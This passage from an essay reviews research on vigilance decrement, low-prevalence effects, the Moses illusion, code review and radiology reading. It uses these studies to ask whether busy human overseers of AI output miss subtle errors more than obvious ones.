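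This can be reconciled with Braun's earlier experiment. A lone odd element is the most distinctive thing in the display even when the difference is faint, whereas the least salient item has more conspicuous neighbours. Braun and Julesz propose that items compete for salience early in vision, and that people remain aware of the winners even outside the focus of attention. If they are right, a second task does most harm when something else in view stands out more than the error. The wrong warfarin dose fits this description, since the patient's name, the bold headings and any odd phrasing all stand out more than an ordinary number. Braun and Julesz also found that telling letter shapes apart took a lot of attention, while telling colours or orientations apart did not. Reading a dose is presumably more like telling letter shapes apart.

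### A long watch

An overseer can also miss more signals after watching for a long time, even without a second task. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this vigilance decrement in 1948, in experiments where people watched for brief, occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, includes detection curves from three laboratories, for sessions of up to two hours. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from about 67% and 72% to just above 50%.

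Scores fell from 85% to 75% in one watch and from 67% to just above 50% in the other. The watch with the higher starting score lost fewer percentage points, which is consistent with the claim. But the laboratories used different tasks, and the two falls are about the same size in log odds.

Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 176 people to watch for signals of either high or low salience. Salience affected both overall performance and how quickly it declined. The claim depends on the difference in the rate of decline, because if salience had affected only overall performance, time on task could have harmed both groups equally.

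Helton and Warm tested two theories of why people get worse at detecting signals the longer they watch. According to the resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources, so a fainter signal should wear people down faster. According to the mindlessness theory, people get bored and their thoughts drift. People who said after the task that they had had more unrelated thoughts did worse overall, but their performance did not decline more steeply. Helton and Warm concluded that the decline came from depleted resources.

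Salience can matter even in short sessions. *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress* (2000) reports that a 12-minute task reproduced both the decline in detection over time and the effect of signal salience found in much longer watches. In 1983, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang used an even more demanding task, in which people watched a series of blurred digits for a zero. Gyles and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that detection can start to decline within five minutes, and as one of the studies suggesting that people lose sensitivity when items come quickly and each takes a lot of processing.

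### Stricter, less sensitive or not looking

Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about why people miss more signals as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* traces the argument to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the missed signals to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suggested that same year that people might be deciding not to look at the display. By 1977, John Swets had reviewed dozens of experiments and concluded that people reliably adopt a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in some experiments, typically by about 20%.

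In 1979, Parasuraman tested which monitoring tasks make people less able to detect signals over time. In one task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone, which they could judge from the sound alone. In another, they heard a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell only when people had to use the remembered standard and the sounds came at 30 a minute instead of 15. A physician who checks a dose against a number seen earlier in the chart also relies on memory, so this kind of decline could make wrong doses harder to catch without affecting the detection of wrong names.

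A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, and in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. But many of these losses may be artefacts. *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* (Fraulini, 2017) recounts that Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that the usual measures of sensitivity are unreliable in vigilance tasks because people raise so few false alarms.

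Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 raises one false alarm in 100 harmless items and catches 37% of the signals. Later the observer becomes half a standard deviation stricter, catches 20% and raises no false alarms. d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, so researchers often substitute a small value, such as half a false alarm. Here that gives a d′ of about 1.7. Sensitivity seems to have fallen, even though only the criterion changed.

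Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani fitted psychometric functions, the curves that relate detection to signal strength, instead of relying on a single hit rate. In the task described in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), 99 people judged for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set value. Between the first four minutes and the last four, their criterion became stricter, their sensitivity fell and they had more lapses. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* reports the same three changes.

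Later studies have confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses but mostly not the lower sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and found only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found no change in sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication and attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion about the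 criterion.

Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that the 99 people in the original experiment still saw the dots as well as before but remembered the standard gap less precisely. This fits Parasuraman's finding, but it fits less well with *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 people also compared the gap between two dots with a set value. The dots appeared in moving visual noise at 40 trials a minute, conditions the researchers chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence against such a loss, and traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a misspecified model. They also concluded that their results count against the resource theory, which Helton and Warm had favoured.

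Helton and Warm's finding about salience doesn't depend on their explanation of it. Gyles and colleagues conclude from earlier work that a stricter criterion accounts for most of the fall in detections during a watch. A stricter criterion also reduces detection of faint signals by more percentage points than detection of conspicuous ones, so the newer studies still support the finding in those terms.

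The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, though some remedies were known to work before the dispute began. In Mackworth's experiments, feedback on performance, a half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Lapses of attention weaken the claim that people miss subtle errors more than obvious ones. The newer studies agree that lapses become more frequent, so we need to know how many occur.

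### Watching numbers

Most vigilance experiments use lights, tones or dots, which are more like a faint nodule on a scan than a clearly printed wrong dose. Gyles and colleagues therefore designed a task in which everything was easy to see. They asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit readings appeared. The readings averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. People had to estimate the average and press a key if they thought the activity was malicious, which it was on 20% of trials.

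The 180 people in the analysis showed no clear decline in performance over 12 minutes. Their hit rate fell by about 1 percentage point and their false alarm rate by slightly less. In the fitted model, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, but the typical error in people's estimates of the average fell from 8.7 to 8.0. The criterion stayed about the same.

The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 10. Adding the estimation error raises this to about 13.3 at the start (√(10² + 8.7²)) and 12.8 at the end. The two kinds of activity differ by 20, so d′ rose only from about 1.5 to 1.6.

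The effect of lapses was also small. According to the model, people who weren't attending still pressed the key about 70% of the time at the start and 56% at the end. Lapses would therefore have made participants miss about 1.5% of even the most blatant attacks at first (5% × 30%) and 3.1% later (7% × 44%). This increase of less than 2 percentage points is far too small to offset the extra misses of subtle signals that a noticeably stricter criterion would cause. However, volunteers in a 12-minute experiment may lapse much less than a physician late in the evening.

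Earlier experiments with symbols gave contradictory results. Gyles and colleagues describe one from 1984 in which people watched pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was a pair that differed by no more than one, but rose when the two digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Later researchers failed to reproduce the rise. In another experiment, people watched for lowercase letters among capitals, and detection declined more steeply when other letters crowded the target or when it appeared away from the centre of vision. The difficulty there may have been in seeing the letters rather than understanding them.

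The evidence that time on task impairs detection of subtle signals more than obvious ones is therefore much stronger for signals that are hard to see than for signals that are hard to interpret. Even the network task differs from checking a draft. Its signals were ambiguous because the readings overlapped, so even a careful participant could not have been certain of the answer. A wrong warfarin dose is unambiguous once the physician looks at the chart, but the physician must first decide to open it, and the network task included no comparable decision.

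### Rare targets

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2005 with experiments on visual search. The effect complicates oversight of AI because errors become rarer as a system improves.

*The vigilance decrement* describes an earlier experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969). Every two seconds, people saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. One disc was larger on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the group. When larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity was, if anything, higher. This suggests that they adopted a stricter criterion, requiring stronger evidence before reporting a larger disc. That is a reasonable response to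 rarity, because a slightly suspicious draft is probably fine if hardly any drafts contain errors.

Baddeley and Colquhoun didn't compare subtle targets with obvious ones, but signal detection theory gives a prediction. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion at

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

standard deviations above the average correct draft, where p is the share of drafts that contain an error. Suppose the reviewer sets it for wrong doses with a d′ of 2. If 36% of drafts contain one, the criterion is 1.29, and the reviewer catches 76% of wrong doses. If 2% do, the criterion rises to 2.95 and the reviewer catches only 17%. Using the same two criteria, detection of wrong names with a d′ of 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85%. Rarity costs 59 percentage points for the subtle error and about 14 for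 the obvious one.

A real physician would probably move the criterion less than this, since sending a patient the wrong dose is much worse than rereading a correct draft. When errors are rare, a reviewer might also stop searching each draft sooner, which would again make obvious errors more likely to be caught than subtle ones. Or the reviewer might stop opening drafts altogether and miss both kinds equally. An experiment that varied both the rarity and the salience of errors, and recorded what people looked at, could distinguish these possibilities.

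Rarity also seems to make long watches worse. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's data, people required more evidence over time before reporting a target, and this shift was larger when targets were rare. The results of the network task may therefore be too reassuring, because one trial in five contained an attack. A physician whose drafting tool makes a mistake in one draft out of fifty is closer to the rare-target conditions, where the shift was largest.

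## Reading experiments: errors of form and errors of meaning

Most AI output is text or code, where subtle errors are usually plausible rather than hard to see. Reading experiments are therefore closer to the physician's drafts than experiments with flashes and dots are, and they suggest why load might make people miss some kinds of error more than others. A reader can find an error of form, such as "warfrin", by looking at one word. To find an error of meaning, the reader has to compare the word with something else, such as an earlier sentence, a remembered fact or a number in the chart. If load takes up the memory needed for that comparison, people should start missing errors of meaning first.

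### Proofreading in noise

In 1974 and 1977, the psychologist Neil Weinstein had students proofread texts in noise and in quiet. They looked for misspellings and for errors visible only from context, such as grammar mistakes. In noise, they found fewer contextual errors but about as many misspellings as in quiet.

The claim predicts this pattern, but Wagenmakers and colleagues would call the pattern borderline, because it depends on noise having no effect at all on misspellings. The task also requires little memory, since a reader can notice that a verb doesn't agree with its subject by remembering a few words rather than something like a patient's prescription.

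Halin, Marsh and colleagues (2014) found that background speech made proofreaders worse at finding errors of meaning and context in ordinary type, but not when the text was set in Haettenschweiler, a heavy, cramped typeface, or covered with visual noise. Perhaps the harder text made people concentrate on the page and shut out the speech. In that case, the original problem was distraction, not a shortage of memory. If speech had used up the memory that proofreaders need for comparisons, harder text should have made the impairment worse.

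Errors of meaning aren't always subtle. Hardly anyone would miss the one in "take your umbrella every evening with food", for example. Sukowski (2018), in *Proofreading as a method to investigate effects of background noise*, mentions an earlier experiment in which semantic errors were easier to find than grammatical ones.

Szalma and Hancock (2011) combined 797 effect sizes from 242 studies and found that the effect of noise varied with the task and with the noise's type, schedule, intensity and duration.

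### The Moses illusion

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answer "two", even if they know that it was Noah. Cantor and Marsh (2017) note in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that readers often see nothing wrong when a text calls the Atlantic the largest ocean, though they later show that they know it is the Pacific.

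*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of such experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first one, which had only four faulty questions, people accepted the false premise 52% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the questions as statements to verify, people accepted it about 27% of the time.

People miss a wrong word more often when it is close in meaning to the right one. In a Dutch experiment from 1990, they accepted 29% of statements with a closely related wrong word and 16% of those with a more distant one. In another, from 1997, the figures were about 25% and 10%. Hannon and Daneman found in 2001 that readers caught 53% to 56% of the close substitutions and 64% to 68% of the distant ones.

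People also miss a wrong word more often when it fits the surrounding text. In a 1993 study, Barton and Sanford described a crash and asked people where the survivors should be buried. In one version, 26% noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, and 80% did when it involved a bicycle. The wrong word was "survivors" both times, but it fits a story about a plane crash better than one about a bicycle crash. Language models produce words that fit their context, so many of their errors are likely to resemble the plane-crash version.

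### The illusion under load

Hurrying makes the illusion stronger. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, listed in Büttner's table, people missed 18% of the distortions when told only to be accurate and 33% when told to be fast as well.

A second task has a less straightforward effect. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, had some students only look for faulty questions, while others also answered the sound ones. The first group caught 62% of the faulty questions and the second 40%, but the first group also rejected 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5% in the second. Putting these averages into the formula for d′, a measure of how well people tell faulty questions from sound ones, gives about 1.5 and 1.4. In the paper's own analysis, sensitivity also did not differ significantly, but students who had to answer as well used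 a stricter criterion for calling a question faulty. Only that group could say "don't know", which they did for 19% of the faulty questions. The two groups treated almost the same share of faulty questions as sound (38% and 37%).

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, put people under more pressure. In each of two experiments, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of them faulty, and could reply that a question couldn't be answered in that form. For each question, they first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid. They then saw the question again, with no deadline or pattern to remember. In the second experiment, the deadline was four seconds and the pattern was harder.

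| Correct responses | With load and deadline | Without | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions, experiment 1 | 20.4% | 35.9% | 15.5 |
| Sound questions, experiment 1 | 89.1% | 92.0% | 2.9 |
| Faulty questions, experiment 2 | 13.3% | 34.4% | 21.1 |
| Sound questions, experiment 2 | 85.9% | 90.8% | 4.9 |

The loss is larger for faulty questions in both percentage points and log odds, though errors on sound ones rose by a slightly larger factor. Lapses can't explain much of the loss, because someone who wasn't processing the questions would have got the sound ones wrong too. Seeing each question twice doesn't seem to explain it either, because a separate group of 50 people who answered only once, without pressure, did about as well overall as the main group on its second attempt.

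This is strong evidence that pressure makes people miss plausible errors, but it doesn't separate the effects of the deadline and the memory task. The accuracy figures for sound questions also combine wrong answers, "don't know" and false alarms, so they don't show whether people became less sensitive or stricter. Sound questions contain no error, so an experiment has to vary how wrong the word is to compare subtle errors with more obvious ones.

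Beucler and colleagues did this in a third experiment with 200 people. Some saw close substitutes such as Moses, and others saw more distant ones such as Goliath. Everyone answered one block of questions under load and another without it. Closeness of meaning tended to affect both accuracy and confidence, even in quick answers. That alone doesn't show whether load reduced detection more for Moses than for Goliath, which is what the claim is about.

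People under load seemed to register some errors they failed to report. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 72% when they fell for the illusion, compared with 90% when they answered a sound question correctly. A physician who approves the wrong dose in a hurry may also feel a little less sure about that draft than about the others.

*A process-dissociation analysis of semantic illusions* offers the most direct support for the idea that load interferes with comparison. People judged sentences true or false under high or low load, and load made them accept more false ones. The analysis attributed this to less checking of the sentence against memory. In its usual form, the method assumes that a reader checks a sentence with probability C and otherwise goes by whether it sounds right, which it does with probability A. The reader therefore accepts

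- a true sentence with probability C + (1 − C)A
- a plausible false one with probability (1 − C)A

and subtracting the second from the first leaves C.

However, a stricter criterion for reporting errors can also lower C. In the experiment by Kamas and colleagues, students who only looked for faults accepted 89% of sound questions and 38% of faulty ones, so C is 51%. Students who also answered the questions accepted 95% and 60%, so C is 35%. We would infer from C that the second group checked much less, even though sensitivity barely differed between the groups. Less checking is a reasonable explanation for the effect of load, but the estimate of C can't establish it without evidence that the criterion stayed the same.

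Load can also come from the text itself. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports that readers detected fewer anomalies when the processing load was higher. Bohan also describes experiments in which Sanford and colleagues tested whether readers noticed a changed word in a text. Readers noticed fewer changes to the verb "met" in "the professor who the student had recently met" than in the easier "the professor who I had recently met". Sanford and colleagues tentatively suggested that the harder sentence leaves a less accessible memory of the word. If so, a physician with plenty of time could still miss errors in a draft because its sentences are convoluted.

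### Code review

Software developers often check each other's code before it goes into a product. Some defects are visible in a single line. Others are "delocalised", meaning that a reviewer has to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. For example, a function may take a column's old position followed by its new one, while code elsewhere calls it with the new position first. Each line looks fine on its own, and AI-written code with such a defect can still pass its tests.

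In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The code contained 22 defects, most of them seeded, and six were delocalised. Forty-five of the reviewers also took a working memory test, in which they memorised letters while doing arithmetic.

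Reviewers with better working memory found more of the delocalised defects. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.24 for these defects and −0.01 for local ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of reviewers, the one with the better memory score also found more delocalised defects. Hannon and Daneman had similarly found that, in the Moses illusion, working memory was related to detecting the wrong word when the context strongly supported it.

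This pattern would be expected if finding delocalised defects requires a comparison in memory, but the evidence is modest. With 45 people, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so much of the difference between them could be due to chance. Time spent reviewing was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.44 for delocalised defects. Reviewers could scroll back and search the code, so a patient reviewer with an average memory could look things up again.

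Comparing different people also doesn't vary the load on them. Baum and colleagues came closer to varying load when they compared how often reviewers found the same type of defect, swapped arguments, in changes of different sizes. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in a 31-line change. In a 490-line change, when it was the first of the two large reviews, they found one such defect 36% of the time and another 32%. If memory were the cause, detection should have fallen more among reviewers with poorer memory, but the data showed no reliable sign of this. The researchers concluded that reviewers might have been overloaded or just put in less effort.

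The small change also contained two local defects. The averages imply that reviewers found these only about half the time, so the delocalised defect was easier to catch. Reviewers could compare the function and the call without remembering much because the whole change had only three parts. A defect that requires a comparison isn't necessarily subtle if both halves are close together.

One result goes against the claim that load mainly harms detection of subtle errors. Reviewers spent about 30 minutes on their first large change but only 21 on their second, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Yet they found the swapped arguments about as often in both reviews. How fresh they reported feeling also had little influence on the number of defects they found. But these results only cover people who stayed to the end. Of the 92 who submitted the small review, 37 dropped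 out during the large ones, and they may have included many of the most tired.

### Where the comparison fails

To catch a factual error, a reader must look at the wrong word, recall the right one and compare the two. Experiments on the Moses illusion suggest that the first two steps often succeed. Kamas and colleagues describe work by Reder and Kusbit in which readers spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it. In other experiments, studying the relevant facts beforehand helped people answer faster and more accurately but didn't help them catch more errors.

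Reder and Kusbit proposed the remaining explanation, that people compare the question with what they remember and accept a partial match. On this account, Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed, but Nixon is not. Drawing attention to the distorted word helps only somewhat. When Kamas and colleagues printed it in capitals, detection rose from 48% to 62% in one experiment and from 53% to 66% in another. Sensitivity improved, but people also became readier to call any question faulty, and they still answered about a quarter of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off with a hard-to-read font, which led people to catch more distortions but answer fewer sound questions correctly.

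Readers can miss a contradiction even when spotting it requires no outside knowledge. When Barton and Sanford asked where to bury the "surviving dead", only 23% of people noticed that the two adjacent words contradict each other. So noticing an error depends on how closely readers compare two things as well as on the distance between them, and a busy physician may compare them less closely.

The Moses experiments mostly use facts people already know, so they don't test whether a busy physician would open the chart.

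## Medical images: subtle and obvious lesions read in limited time

Radiologists who look for cancer do much the same job as people who oversee AI. Most of the images they read are normal, a few contain a lesion, and some lesions are much easier to see than others. Researchers can also control exactly how long a reader sees an image, which is harder with a page of text.

In *Lung lesions* (1988), Oestmann, Greene and colleagues showed four readers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious lung cancers and 40 healthy people. The readers saw the X-rays for 0.25 seconds, 1 second, 4 seconds or as long as they liked.

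Readers who get only a glimpse of an image might change how readily they report a cancer. To account for this, the researchers used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which traces how the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise together as readers become more willing to report a cancer. They compared hit rates at the same false alarm rate, 20%. With unlimited time, readers detected 74% of subtle cancers and 98% of obvious ones. With 0.25 seconds, they detected 30% of subtle cancers and 70% of obvious ones.

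A stricter criterion can't explain these losses, because the false alarm rate is the same throughout. Detection fell by 29% of its original level for obvious cancers and by 59% for subtle ones, whereas lapses alone would have lowered both rates by the same proportion.

Whether limited viewing time reduced the detection of subtle cancers more than obvious ones depends on the scale used to measure the reduction. The detection rates below come from Oestmann and colleagues. The other figures are calculated from those rates, with d′ based on the standard assumption of normal curves of equal width.

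| Measure | Subtle cancers | Obvious cancers | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% → 30% (44 points lost) | 98% → 70% (28 points lost) | Subtle |
| d′ | 1.49 → 0.32 (1.17 lost) | 2.90 → 1.37 (1.53 lost) | Obvious |
| Share of d′ lost | 79% | 53% | Subtle |
| Log odds of detection | 1.05 → −0.85 (1.89 lost) | 3.89 → 0.85 (3.04 lost) | Obvious |
| Miss rate | 26% → 70% (2.7 times) | 2% → 30% (15 times) | Obvious |

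The claim therefore holds for the number of additional cancers readers miss. Among 100 cancers of each kind, readers given only a glimpse miss an additional 44 subtle cancers and an additional 28 obvious ones. But their ability to detect cancers, measured in d′, fell further for obvious cancers than for subtle ones, so the experiment doesn't show that haste reduces this ability more for subtle cancers.

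Even the d′ result is fragile, because it depends on a detection rate close to 100%. If readers with unlimited time had detected 95.5% of obvious cancers instead of 98%, the two losses of d′ would have been equal. That difference is about four of the 160 readings (four readers, 40 obvious cancers each).

With the short viewing time, readers detected 70% of obvious cancers, which also doesn't fit either of the simple models of lower sensitivity. If the short viewing time had lowered each d′ value by 1.17, they would have detected 81%. If it had lowered each by 79%, they would have detected 41%.

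### What viewing time leaves out

Even when their time was "unlimited", the readers probably looked at each X-ray only briefly. In a follow-up by Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1993), *Chest “gestalt” and detectability of lung lesions*, three readers with no time limit averaged 4.0 seconds per X-ray. This may be why, in the earlier experiment, detection fell considerably only when the time limit was below 4 seconds. The results are weak evidence of how a radiologist would perform with two minutes for an image instead of five.

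The follow-up also made some X-rays harder to read by turning them on their side or upside down. The images contained the same information, but readers became worse at detecting both subtle and obvious cancers, whether they had little time or plenty. They didn't take significantly longer over the rotated images (4.4 seconds on average), so they did little to make up for the difficulty.

Long hours are another kind of load, and may affect radiologists differently from limited viewing time. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite a study of more than a million women in which radiologists' cancer detection rate did not fall with time on task, contrary to what most laboratory experiments on long watches would suggest. The overall rate could hide a drop in detection of only the subtlest cancers, but probably not a large drop across all cancers.

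### Why faint lesions take longer

Readers may need more time for faint lesions because they have to compare them with something else, as they do with errors of meaning in a text. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, made 24 X-rays that each contained one artificial nodule, a small round shadow. The nodules were all the same size, but some blended into the surrounding anatomy more than others. Before adding any time pressure, the researchers had four radiologists sort the nodules by visibility with no time limit.

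Three other readers then saw the X-rays for 0.06 to 0.48 seconds. A cross had already marked the spot to look at, and they only had to decide whether there was a nodule there. The effect of viewing time depended significantly on how visible the nodule was. Detection stopped improving after 0.18 seconds, and even at 0.48 seconds readers detected only 53% of the least visible nodules, compared with 84% of the moderately visible ones and all of the most visible.

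Looking at the same spot for longer evidently wasn't enough. In an eye-tracking test, four radiologists searching freely often looked from a nodule to another part of the X-ray and back, apparently to compare the nodule with normal structures such as blood vessels. They did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. A reader who skips these comparisons to save time would miss mostly faint nodules. But the radiologists also made them for 86% of the nodules they looked at but didn't report, so a comparison doesn't guarantee the right answer. This part of the study used only six nodules.

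The same researchers had earlier found that radiologists never looked closely at 30% of the nodules they missed, and looked at the other 70% but didn't report them. Manning, Ethell and Donovan also found, in *Missed lung cancer from the posteroanterior chest radiograph*, that readers had looked at most nodules. Faintness therefore affects interpretation as well as detection. Manning and colleagues also calculated each nodule's conspicuity from its physical characteristics, but this correlated poorly with how well readers did. How often unhurried readers find a lesion is probably a better measure of its salience.

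Making radiologists look at every part of an image doesn't stop them from missing lesions. Carmody and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists who viewed chest X-rays in six separate sections found no more nodules than when they saw the whole image. They also raised 37% more false alarms, presumably because they could no longer compare a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest.

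### Older computer aids

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader to check. A mark makes a cancer easier to notice. If the software misses a cancer, it fails silently, and a reader who has come to rely on the marks may miss the cancer too.

In a British trial, 50 professional readers examined mammograms (breast X-rays) from 180 women, once with marks from a program called ImageChecker and once without. The marks had no significant effect on average. The trial included few cancers that the program had missed, so *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested readers on a new set of mammograms with 30 cancers, only 10 of which the program had marked correctly. Twenty readers from the trial examined this set with the marks, and 19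 other readers examined it without them.

| What the program had done | Detected without marks | Detected with marks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% | 9 |
| Marked only other areas | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% | 25 |

Detection fell most for cancers in unmarked images, which were also the hardest to find without the program. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but with those excluded, detection in unmarked images still fell from 54% to 33%.

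Readers with the program also recalled fewer healthy women for further tests when the image had no marks, 6% instead of 12%. Combining these rates with the hit rates gives a d′ of about 1.07 without the program and 0.75 with it, and a criterion 0.38 standard deviations stricter with the program. Slightly more than half the loss therefore comes from the stricter criterion. This fits the two explanations that Alberdi and colleagues consider likely. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it.

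Readers had some reason to apply a stricter criterion to unmarked images. The program marked most cancers and a lot of healthy tissue, so an image without marks was probably normal. The readers had also learned to expect this in the trial, and nobody told them the program would do much worse on the new set. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than before. However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may be due to who was in each group.

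Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, avoided that problem by reanalysing the original trial, in which every reader had seen every case both with and without the program's marks. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the program. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so it gave less help with the cancers that readers were more likely to miss.

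With the marks, the 44 less accurate readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six most accurate detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Out of 3,000 readings of cancers, the first group made about 32 more detections and the second about 13 fewer. Such effects could easily disappear in an average.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the loss is based on only about 90 readings. They also picked the best readers by their scores without the program, and people chosen for high scores tend to do somewhat worse the next time, though the researchers think this had little influence. When they sorted the cancers by whether the program had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group, so the analysis doesn't establish that missing marks caused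 the loss.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Kunar and colleagues studied how untrained volunteers relied on marks when searching mammograms for images of masses that the researchers had pasted in. In one experiment, only 2% of the mammograms contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60% of these, appeared in the wrong place in 20% and was absent in the other 20%.

People missed 5.6% of the cancers inside a box, 14.8% when the box was in the wrong place and 25.8% when there was no box. In total, they missed about 11.5% of cancers, compared with 10.2% for a separate group who never saw boxes, so the boxes brought no overall benefit. People missed far more of the cancers without a box when cancers were rare. When half of the mammograms contained a cancer, they missed only 1.7% of them.

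Kunar and colleagues also compared cancers with benign masses, which were smoother and easier to find. Among people who never saw boxes, making masses rare raised the miss rate from 2.7% to 8.5% for benign masses and from 8.5% to 20.0% for cancers. The miss rate therefore rose by about twice as many percentage points for cancers, but by a larger factor for benign masses.

A further experiment added boxes to mark the masses. When masses were common and the boxes were correct, people missed about 2% of both kinds. Without a box, they missed 4.6% of benign masses and 13.5% of cancers. As in Braun's experiment on divided attention, the two miss rates start at almost the same level, so the larger loss for the less visible masses doesn't depend on the scale used to measure misses. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found the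 same pattern in d′. But a box in the wrong place raised both miss rates to similar levels, 22.3% for benign masses and 24.8% for cancers.

These experiments varied the help people got but not their workload. In one of Kunar and Watson's experiments, volunteers had 10 seconds for each image but answered in less than 2 on average, so a lack of time doesn't explain why they relied on the boxes. Overseers can come to rely on the software's marks even when they aren't busy, although a heavy workload would give them another reason to search only the marked areas.

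Kunar and Watson also tested warnings. Telling people that the boxes could make them miss a cancer had no effect. Telling them that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored reduced misses when a box was in the wrong place, and people still benefited from correct boxes. But when only 10% of images contained a cancer, this second warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

Showing the software's boxes only after people have searched the image may work better. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer cancers overall with this order, without more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials. Kunar also cites evidence that people inspect less of an image on the first look if they know the software will check it afterwards.

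Wrong advice about what a lesion means can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

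### AI support in a Swedish screening trial

The record of the older programs is a poor guide to how useful current AI is. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

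Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. Because detection rose without a higher rate of false alarms, d′ for the whole procedure increased from about 2.8 to 3.0. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The detection rates need careful interpretation because the trial could count a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it later. These "interval cancers" occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional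 cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening.

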